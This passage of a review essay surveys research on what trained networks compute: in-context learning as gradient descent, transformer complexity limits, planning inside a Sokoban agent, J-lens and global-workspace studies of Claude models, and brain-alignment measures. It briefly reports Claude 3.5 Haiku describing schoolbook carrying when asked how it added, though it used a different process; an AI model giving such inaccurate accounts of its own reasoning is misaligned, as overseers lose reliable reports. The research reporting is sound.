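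The authors call these trained networks mesa-optimisers, a term Hubinger and colleagues had used for learned optimisers. The networks do reduce a loss when they are used. But a single step from a fixed starting point follows a formula and compares no alternatives, so it is a weaker example of search than several steps would be. The loss is also only the error on the examples in the prompt, which is very different from a goal about the outside world.

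Other researchers dispute which algorithm such networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the one-weight case, this means dividing Σ yᵢxᵢ by the sum of the squared inputs, which gives the correct weight for both pairs of examples: 10/5 = 2 and 20/10 = 2. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) examines the difference between what a transformer can implement and what training finds. According to the overview *Context Collapse* (2026), the best weights in that paper's setting carry out one gradient step with different step sizes in different directions.

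### Do language models learn this way?

All these networks trained only on regression problems. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed more broadly that GPT models learn from a prompt by implicit fine-tuning, as if the examples had temporarily updated their weights. They based this on a mathematical correspondence between attention and gradient descent, and on experiments in which prompting and real fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour in similar ways.

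The main reply came from Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They argue that the earlier work supports the claim that some weights make a transformer imitate gradient descent, but not the claim that ordinary pre-training produces such weights, because most text on the internet isn't a series of solved regression problems. They also calculate that in LLaMa-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, the published construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of matrices need to match the construction, and two matrices full of non-zero entries can have a product that is mostly zeros.

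Shen and colleagues have better evidence about order. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order. When the researchers gave LLaMa-7B a prompt containing eight labelled news stories, in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed with the order. The probabilities changed much less when they fine-tuned the model on the same stories, even with methods that process examples a few at a time.

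Fine-tuning and prompting also led to different predictions. After fine-tuning on eight news stories, the model labelled 42% of new ones correctly. It needed 512 stories to reach 69%, about the same accuracy as with a few stories in the prompt. The authors suggest that the model may recognise a familiar task from the prompt and apply what it already knows, which would explain why so few examples are enough. They could not test every part of the network for a hidden gradient step, so they ruled out a general equivalence but not a more limited one.

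A result from Google Research shows why a mathematical equivalence can't settle the matter. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer layer as a particular change to the weights in its feed-forward part. Suppose that part multiplies its input by 2, and the prompt raises the input from 3 to 4, so the output rises from 6 to 8. Without the prompt, raising the weight from 2 to 8/3 would also give 8. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the proof to every token and every layer of a more realistic transformer.

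But the computer never makes this change to the weights. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including a network's random weights before training. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes from successive tokens have the form of gradient descent, and they point out that any series of additions to a weight can be written that way if the loss can be chosen freely. They think the interesting part is the content of each change, which is how much one more token alters the output of attention.

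Experiments on trained language models point to other mechanisms. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared two kinds of attention head in several models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, while function-vector heads pass on a compact summary of the task. In larger models, learning from a few examples depended mostly on the function-vector heads. This fits the suggestion that the model recognises the task, although it doesn't show how the heads produce their summary. On present evidence, a small transformer can learn to do something very close to gradient descent, but nobody has shown that large language models usually learn from a prompt this way.

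### How much fits into one pass

Some theorems establish limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, whatever its weights. The number of layers is fixed, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input adds more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

To work out which problems a transformer cannot solve in one pass, theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey this approach in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, for example as its square, but the longest path through the circuit must stay within a fixed limit. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Such a circuit can imitate a transformer layer by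 layer, using majority gates to compute the averages in attention, so in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰.

The proof assumes that the number of digits in each of the transformer's internal values grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the proof to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. If the number of digits is fixed, the limit is stricter, and the transformer can't even take a majority vote over long enough inputs.

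Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list problems that probably lie outside TC⁰. One is simulating any finite-state machine, a device that switches between a fixed number of states as it reads each symbol. Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps is an example. Another is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the TC⁰ limit as evidence that a transformer can't do this directly in general. Nobody has proved that these problems are outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ for an input of length n), although most theorists don't expect it to.

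The limits also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a given network may still handle every input it receives in practice. In the cups example, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of items, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. Millidge's argument that a forward pass is too short for a long search therefore needs qualifying, because some long sequences of steps have parallel shortcuts, though others probably do not.

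A chain of thought avoids the limit by adding sequential steps. The model can write down where the ball is after each swap, so each new pass needs only the last position and the next swap. The benefit depends on how long the chain may be for an input of n tokens.

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Grows as the logarithm of n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
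| Grows in proportion to n | Any finite-state machine, and some harder problems |
| Grows as any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer with unlimited memory can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the results for chains that grow in proportion to n or as a power of n. They showed how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token in the chain records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the earlier movements, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there.

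The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered transformer. For chains of unlimited length, Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang and colleagues (2026) have proved the result for the softmax attention that real models use. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical. Short chains aren't always enough, however. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves minimum chain lengths for tasks such as multiplying numbers or finding a median, but only for transformers whose attention picks out the highest-scoring tokens instead of spreading over all of them.

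These theorems also don't show what a transformer will learn in training. One example is parity, the problem of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Parity is in TC⁰, so the limit on one pass doesn't exclude it, but it is very hard for transformers to learn. With a chain of thought, the model can update its answer after each digit, so for 1, 0, 1, 1 it would write odd, odd, even, odd. Each step depends only on the previous answer and the next digit. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a guarantee for learning parity that is much better with these intermediate steps than without them. A chain of thought can therefore make a problem easier to learn even when a single pass could in principle solve it.

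### No agreed measure of simplicity

No theory yet predicts which function a network will learn. Older learning theory predicts that a model will perform well on new inputs if it can fit only a limited range of patterns. This doesn't cover networks that can memorise random labels, because they can fit almost anything. Many researchers suppose that training favours simple functions, but they haven't agreed on a measure of simplicity that predicts the result of training.

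Three measures may each capture part of what training favours, but none lets a researcher calculate from a network's design and data what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. The first is the size of the smallest circuit that computes a function, although parity (whether a string of binary digits has an odd number of 1s) has a tiny circuit and is still hard to learn. The second is sensitivity, or how easily a small change in the input alters the output. It accounts better for parity, since changing any digit reverses the answer. The third is flatness, or how little the loss rises when the trained weights change slightly.

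Theory has been more useful for narrower questions. For example, an analysis of how activity inside a network changes with its width lets engineers choose the step size on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. This helps them train the larger model efficiently, but it doesn't predict which function the model will learn. A language model could learn any of an enormous number of functions that fit its training data about equally well, and researchers still have to train it and study it to find out which one it learned.

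## What experiments inside trained networks have found

A researcher can record every value inside a neural network while it runs, repeat the run exactly, and change any value along the way. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain. It is still hard to work out what the values stand for and which of them affect the output.

### Reading activity and changing it

Researchers can test what a network represents by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's internal activity. A linear probe only multiplies each activity value by a weight and adds up the results, so it can compute little on its own. If it succeeds on the internal activity while the same kind of probe fails on the raw input, the network has probably computed the property and stored it in an accessible form.

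The network may still not use the information a probe finds. Suppose two units, a and b, always have the same value, and the network's output is 3a. A probe can predict the output perfectly from b, but setting b to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting a to zero makes the output zero. Because the two units always match, it takes an intervention like this to find out which one the network uses.

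Researchers intervene in several ways. Ablation switches off part of a network to see what stops working. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activity. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and then on "The capital of Italy is", copying the activity at one layer from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activity carried either the country or the answer. Interventions can mislead, because a network may fail simply because its activity has moved far outside the normal range. Researchers commonly check for this by trying random changes of the same size.

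An attribution graph shows which features (recurring patterns of activity that researchers have extracted and labelled) contributed to a network's answer to one prompt, and which earlier features contributed to those. To draw it, researchers replace parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret, so they need to confirm the graph by changing the same features in the original network.

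### A Sokoban agent that plans

The most complete evidence of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A good move may therefore depend on what has to happen much later.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they gave it no model of how moves change the board and no procedure for looking ahead. It became very good at the puzzle game Sokoban, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This looks like planning, but a complicated set of heuristics might have the same effect.

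Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent that had trained for 250 million moves on boards with 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent runs its three layers three times before each move, and each layer keeps 32 values for every square. The researchers would call its behaviour planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

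They first labelled every square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could instead be "never". They could assign the labels only after the game was over, because the labels describe what the agent goes on to do.

Linear probes with only 160 weights predicted both labels from the agent's activity far better than probes applied to the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped very little, which suggests that the agent stores its information about each square at the matching position in its layers.

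When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In selected games, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one or reassigned a box to another target. Selected examples are weak evidence, but a measurement over 1,000 games supports them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved steadily, as they should if the agent was refining a plan.

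To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the relevant direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran it on 200 levels of each type and compared the results with those from adding random patterns of similar size.

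| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success varied widely among the random patterns, so the smaller gap for boxes in the first layer is less convincing than the others. The training history adds some support, because over the first 50 million moves the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

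Probes can show that a plan exists without explaining how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another DRC agent with the same three-layer design. Each layer keeps 32 values, called channels, for every square, so the agent has 96 channels. They inspected each channel and found that 59 store planned movements. If a box is going to move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares and a "right" channel at the next two. Some channels hold moves due within about ten steps and others hold later ones, so the agent can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

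The researchers then wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute them from the current board, and the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels lowered that share by 10.5%, whereas wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed individual channels to make the agent choose a different move. Changing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe's pattern, and changing the agent channels worked in 53.2%, compared with 20.7%. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the move.

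The network builds its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Others extend each segment by a square or so at a time, favouring straight lines over turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes for a box remain, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active.

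The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and the researchers also predicted from this account that longer routes would need stronger extension. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

### Is the agent a learned optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their agent shows that there are agentic mesa-optimisers, meaning learned optimisers that pursue a goal through their actions. They contrast it with the transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression problems. Those transformers reduce an error but don't act in an environment.

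Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both a search and an internal objective. The evidence for search is strong. The agent keeps several partial routes active, extends them, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest. It does this from scratch for each board, and the process can continue on a board much larger than any in training.

The objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels behave like a value function, an estimate of how good each move is, and they don't identify a separate part that scores complete plans and picks the best. Targets strengthen the routes that lead to them, obstacles weaken routes, and the agent takes the strongest one. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels contain no such penalty. The agent still tends to take short routes, without measuring their length, because their two ends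 meet sooner. The researchers used this weakness to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

The agent therefore qualifies if an objective can be implicit in how a search works, but it is a doubtful case if the search has to use a separate objective. The difference matters in practice because somebody could replace a separate objective and keep the search, whereas in this agent the same weights carry both. On either reading, the agent shows that gradient descent can produce more than stored responses to familiar inputs.

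The agent's design, DRC, made search easier than it would be in a language model because it repeats its layers and carries its activity from one move to the next. A transformer has no such loop within a forward pass. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more conventional image-processing design, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

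### Intermediate steps in language models

The evidence from language models covers shorter plans and much less of the network. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of attribution-graph studies of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin, although "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the Texas features with those of another state changed the answer to that state's capital.

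When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the second line, and changing those features changed the line. When it added two numbers, one path estimated the size of the total while a parallel path computed the last digit. Asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying, as people do when they write about addition, rather than the process the researchers had traced.

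Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found similar intermediate steps in later Claude models with a different tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It measures how a small change to the activity at one layer would, on average, change what the model writes. Let h be a token's vector at some layer, and let h_final be the last layer's vector for that token or a later one. The lens averages the slopes of h_final with respect to h over 1,000 samples of text:

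J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here W is the network's final calculation, which turns a vector into a score for every token, and norm is a rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words that the current activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts emphasises the words that the activity generally makes more likely and reduces effects that depend on one sentence.

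The lens also assigns each word a direction in the network's activity, so researchers can swap one concept for another. If the directions for "spider" and "ant" were at right angles, and the activity measured 4 along the first and 1 along the second, the swap would change these to 1 and 4 and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but it answered 6 after researchers swapped "spider" for "ant".

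After the opening line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" as the model began the next line, which the model ended with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which is good evidence that the planned ending shapes the words leading up to it.

Across 50 two-step questions, replacing the unspoken middle step with a different one changed the answer to match in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The steps of longer chains can also appear in order. As Opus 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49.

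### Collections of heuristics

Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding suggests that a model can get a correct answer without using the textbook algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues reached a broader version of this conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found that language models rely on many units for simple arithmetic, each of which responds to a numerical pattern and makes answers that fit it more likely. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

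For example, when a network is given 47 + 38, one unit might make totals from 80 to 89 more likely, and another might do the same for totals that end in 5. Neither unit computes the whole sum, but only 85 fits both rules. With enough rules of this kind, a network could answer every sum within its usual range, and a probe could read the correct total from its later layers. Larger numbers would distinguish this network from one that carries digits, because carrying works for numbers of any length, while a rule for totals in the eighties is useless for totals in the thousands.

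Whether such a combination counts as an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. An estimate within the right group of ten plus the correct last digit always gives the exact answer, so the combination is a valid procedure wherever both parts work. The evidence counts against a single general method that would keep working outside the training range.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict where planets would go next. Newton's law of gravity explains such orbits with one rule, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. A network that had learned this rule should adapt easily to predicting forces. When the researchers trained the transformer further to predict them, it failed to apply Newton's law and behaved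 as if it had learned task-specific heuristics.

The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't require knowledge of the underlying law. This is true of people too, since Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. Further training shows what a network can easily learn next, which isn't quite the same as what it computed before. The result is therefore less direct evidence about the original mechanism than an intervention would be. The method is still a harder test than predicting more orbits of the same kind, because a general law should be useful for a new task.

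Models may also use a shortcut for two-step recall. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, examines a possible one in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a collection of replies that Anthropic invited. If a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might first identify France and then look up its capital. Or it might combine a general pattern for French things with a pattern for capitals, and reach Paris without identifying the country as a separate step. Swapping France for another country could change the answer in either case, so a changed answer would not show which method the model used.

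The timing of the steps helps to distinguish these possibilities. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which fits two successive steps. Nanda finds this persuasive. But when he and two students tried the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that their questions were easy enough for the model to use the shortcut. They reproduced several of the study's other results, but not the ones on poetry and arithmetic. He says mistakes in their experiment or the weaker model could explain these failures.

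Heuristics and step-by-step processing can occur together in one network. Opus 4.5 might use a bag of heuristics for each small sum and still pass through 21 and 42 in the right order. Likewise, the Sokoban agent's search depends on simple preferences, such as continuing straight ahead. The question of whether a network "reasons or uses heuristics" can therefore be answered only for a particular task and level of detail.

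### A possible global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues go further and compare the concepts that the J-lens finds with global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run side by side without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where other processes can use it. For instance, people adjust their posture without noticing, but they can hold a shopping plan in mind, describe it and reason about it.

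The researchers call the corresponding part of a model's activity the J-space. They define it as the activity that a small number of J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, can account for. The lens selects these directions for their effect on what the model says, so that effect would be unsurprising, but it would be interesting if they also did the other jobs of a workspace.

One experiment gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked, the model then said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. The swap showed that continuing the text and spotting the inserted sentence did not use the swapped concept. The J-lens readings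 alone would not have revealed this, because across eight passages the name of the language appeared about equally often in all these tasks.

Whether information appears in the J-space can also depend on the task. The model can break lines of text at about the right length, but the lens shows no character count while it does so. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping those numbers changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

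The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. This suggests that a chain of thought can store some of the information that the J-space would otherwise hold.

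The capacity of this space is limited, as the theory predicts. About 25 directions are active at a time, but many stand for related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, with one or two at any single layer. The researchers also mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activity changed gradually with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other. The theory predicts something similar in the brain, where a faint signal either becomes conscious or fades.

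The findings also differ substantially from the theory. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information moves forwards through the layers rather than around recurrent loops as in a brain. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a blog post that reproduces a small part of the work on an open model, says the findings do not show whether models have it.

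The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark in their reply. They are struck that training produced such an organisation without anyone designing it, and they suggest that brains and networks may have arrived at a shared solution to flexible thinking. They also stress what Claude lacks, including a body, lasting memories of events, and brain-like activity that continues without input.

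Dehaene and Naccache proposed giving the model tests originally designed for people. In one that Anthropic adapted, a passage hinted at a concept such as France without naming it, and the model was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the concept from early workspace layers left the model's ability to name France largely intact, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Dehaene and Naccache compare the role of these layers to that of the prefrontal cortex in suppressing a habitual response.

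Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds numbers may have a human parallel, since people also invent explanations of their own mental processes. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, participants often fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose, and then give reasons for choosing it. The comparison is reasonable, but a language model can also produce a false account by repeating how people usually explain addition.

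Four other researchers who replied, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, divide the claim into three versions. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible use, and the four think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger version is that these representations form one connected stream, with shared mechanisms and a common limit on capacity. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace, including specialised modules that all receive its contents. The four remain unconvinced that the representations form one stream, partly because the J-lens selects influential directions, which might be widely used for many unrelated reasons.

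Their division seems the right way to read the findings. The swaps and ablations give good evidence that the networks functionally resemble human thought: some information is available for report and reasoning, while much of the processing doesn't depend on it. They don't yet show that the mechanisms are also similar.

### How much the experiments explain

Even in the small Sokoban agent, 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation. Large language models are understood far less completely. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that an attribution graph explains a model's behaviour only on the prompt the graph was built for, whereas their analysis of the agent's weights applies to every board. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the available methods are still far from explaining all the behaviours and abilities of language models.

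The J-lens works on any text, but it directly finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss a phrase or a concept with no word of its own. It mainly finds information a model has stored, and Nanda notes that it reveals little about how the model computed that information. He also expects many false positives.

A single percentage can't show how much such a method explains. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a model's activity. When Gurnee and colleagues split the activity for a concept into parts inside and outside the J-space, the inside part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation but had most of the influence on what the model reported. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part. The remaining activity may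 matter just as much for grammar, line breaks and other routine work that the lens doesn't explain.

The same experiments are only weak evidence of how planning changes with model size. When the researchers told Claude models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. But on the two-step questions, swaps succeeded no more often in Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Sonnet 4.5. A higher success rate could also mean that the lens finds a model's concepts more easily, not that the model plans more. A cleaner test would compare models that differ only in size, on a planning task that even the smallest can do.

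## Comparing network activity with brain recordings

Gurnee and colleagues compared language models with a theory of the human brain, but they didn't record any brains. Other researchers give a network and a person the same sentences, record the activity in both, and measure brain alignment, which is how well the two sets of recordings match. Most of the human data come from three methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, but these changes lag several seconds behind the neurons' activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through the scalp within milliseconds, but it is hard to tell where in the brain it came from. Electrodes on the surface of the brain show precisely when and where activity occurs, but only patients who need them for medical reasons have them.

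### Two ways to measure a match

An encoding model predicts the brain's activity from the network's. Suppose a network represents each word with the values h₁, h₂ and so on. For one voxel or electrode, the researcher fits a weight b for each value, plus a constant c:

predicted signal = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … + c

For instance, if the fitted weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is 0, a word with the values 2 and 1 has a predicted signal of 3. The researcher fits the weights on one part of the recording and predicts the rest, called the held-out data. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. As with linear probes, researchers keep the formula simple so that it can compute little on its own.

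Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the brain responds a little differently to the same sentence each time. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation the recordings allow, and often divide a model's correlation by it, so published scores can be much higher than the actual correlations. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) estimates a ceiling of 0.32 for fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. The best network's adjusted score was 0.65, which corresponds to an actual correlation of about 0.21.

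The other standard method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), needs no fitted weights. The researcher measures how similar the network's activity is for every pair of sentences, does the same for the brain's activity, and correlates the two lists. The sentences "the dog bit the man", "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the boy" show why the choice of pairs matters. One simple model might count shared words, and another might count shared roles (who bit, what happened, and who was bitten). The brain similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

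| Pair of sentences | Shared words | Shared roles | Brain similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.2 |
| "The dog bit the man" and "the dog bit the boy" | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.7 |
| "The man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the boy" | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.3 |

If we rank the pairs in each column and correlate the ranks, the correlation with the brain is 0.87 for the role model and −0.87 for the word model. The word model's correlation is negative because the first pair is the most similar in that model but the least similar in this brain.

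RSA can compare brain activity with anything that yields similarities between examples, including diagrams of sentences' grammar. It also needs fewer examples than an encoding model. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used RSA for this reason. The study had fMRI data from 170 people who thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, but each person saw only about 23 objects, too few to fit a useful encoding model.

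The two methods can give different results for the same network. An encoding model can give a high weight to a few values and ignore the rest, so it may match brain recordings well using only a small part of the network's activity. RSA usually counts all the values equally, so it can miss information that accounts for little of the activity. In research on vision, *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes that networks rank differently on brain alignment depending on the measure.

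This line of research first became influential in the study of vision. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues showed that networks trained only to recognise objects could predict the responses of neurons in the higher visual areas of monkeys, and that networks that were better at recognition tended to predict the neurons better. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language after comparing 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading and listening. Transformers that predict the next word from the preceding ones did best, and some came close to the noise ceiling on one dataset. Models that were better at predicting words also tended to match the brain more closely. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction also shapes the brain's language system.

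### Deeper layers and later responses

A high score doesn't show whether a network and a brain go through similar stages. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) looked for such stages in nine epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor the condition. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast story of about 5,000 words. The researchers gave the story's text to GPT2-XL, an older language model with 48 layers, and recorded its activity for each word at every layer.

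They then fitted a separate encoding model for every combination of electrode, layer and time, from two seconds before the start of each word to two seconds after it, in steps of 25 milliseconds. This made 7,728 models for each electrode. For every layer, they looked for the time at which its activity best predicted brain activity.

In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area and is important for grammar and meaning, the early layers matched brain activity best near the start of the word and deeper layers matched it best later. The correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best match was 0.85. This figure describes only the order of the layers, and the accuracy of their predictions was much lower. The order was just as clear in two regions of the temporal lobe, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. In one of these, the temporal pole, the first layer matched best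 about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. An area close to where the brain first processes sound showed no clear order.

These results come from words that GPT2-XL had predicted correctly, but the researchers found the same order for words it had not predicted, and again with the newer model Llama 2. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the early layers represent the previous word, the last layers represent the current one, and those in between are a mixture of the two. They replaced the middle layers with 10,000 sets of artificial ones, made by blending the first and last layers in changing proportions. The real layers followed the brain's timing significantly better. Goldstein and colleagues also tried hand-built descriptions of each word's sounds, parts, grammar and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well and did not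 show the same order, although the researchers say that other versions might do better.

The order is more informative than a high score, since a flaw that raised the scores of all layers equally wouldn't produce it. But any system that starts with a word and gradually combines it with its context might produce the same order. Goldstein and colleagues describe large differences between how transformers and the brain process language. A transformer's layers are separate sets of weights, each used once for a word, whereas the brain's sequence unfolded over time within a single region. They suggest that this region may work more like a recurrent network, which repeatedly processes its own output. They also note that language models train on as many words as a person would hear in hundreds or thousands of years.

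### How much simple features explain

Any two systems that respond to the same story will have something in common simply because the story is the same. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues examined how much of the match between language models and brains can be explained this way. Using one of the datasets behind the 2021 results, they found that sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings could largely explain the brain scores of trained language models. A static embedding is a list of values that represents a word the same way in every sentence. The researchers first replaced pronouns with the words they referred to. The meaning of words in context and the structure of sentences added only a little to the explanation.

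How researchers choose the held-out data can also inflate the scores. Suppose a voxel's signal drifts upwards as someone reads a passage, with values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 for five successive sentences. If the researcher holds out only the third sentence, an encoding model can predict 1.2 from any information that places that sentence between the second and the fourth. A network's activity can easily provide this information, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and often some words. The model then scores well without having captured how the brain processes language. Holding out whole passages prevents this.

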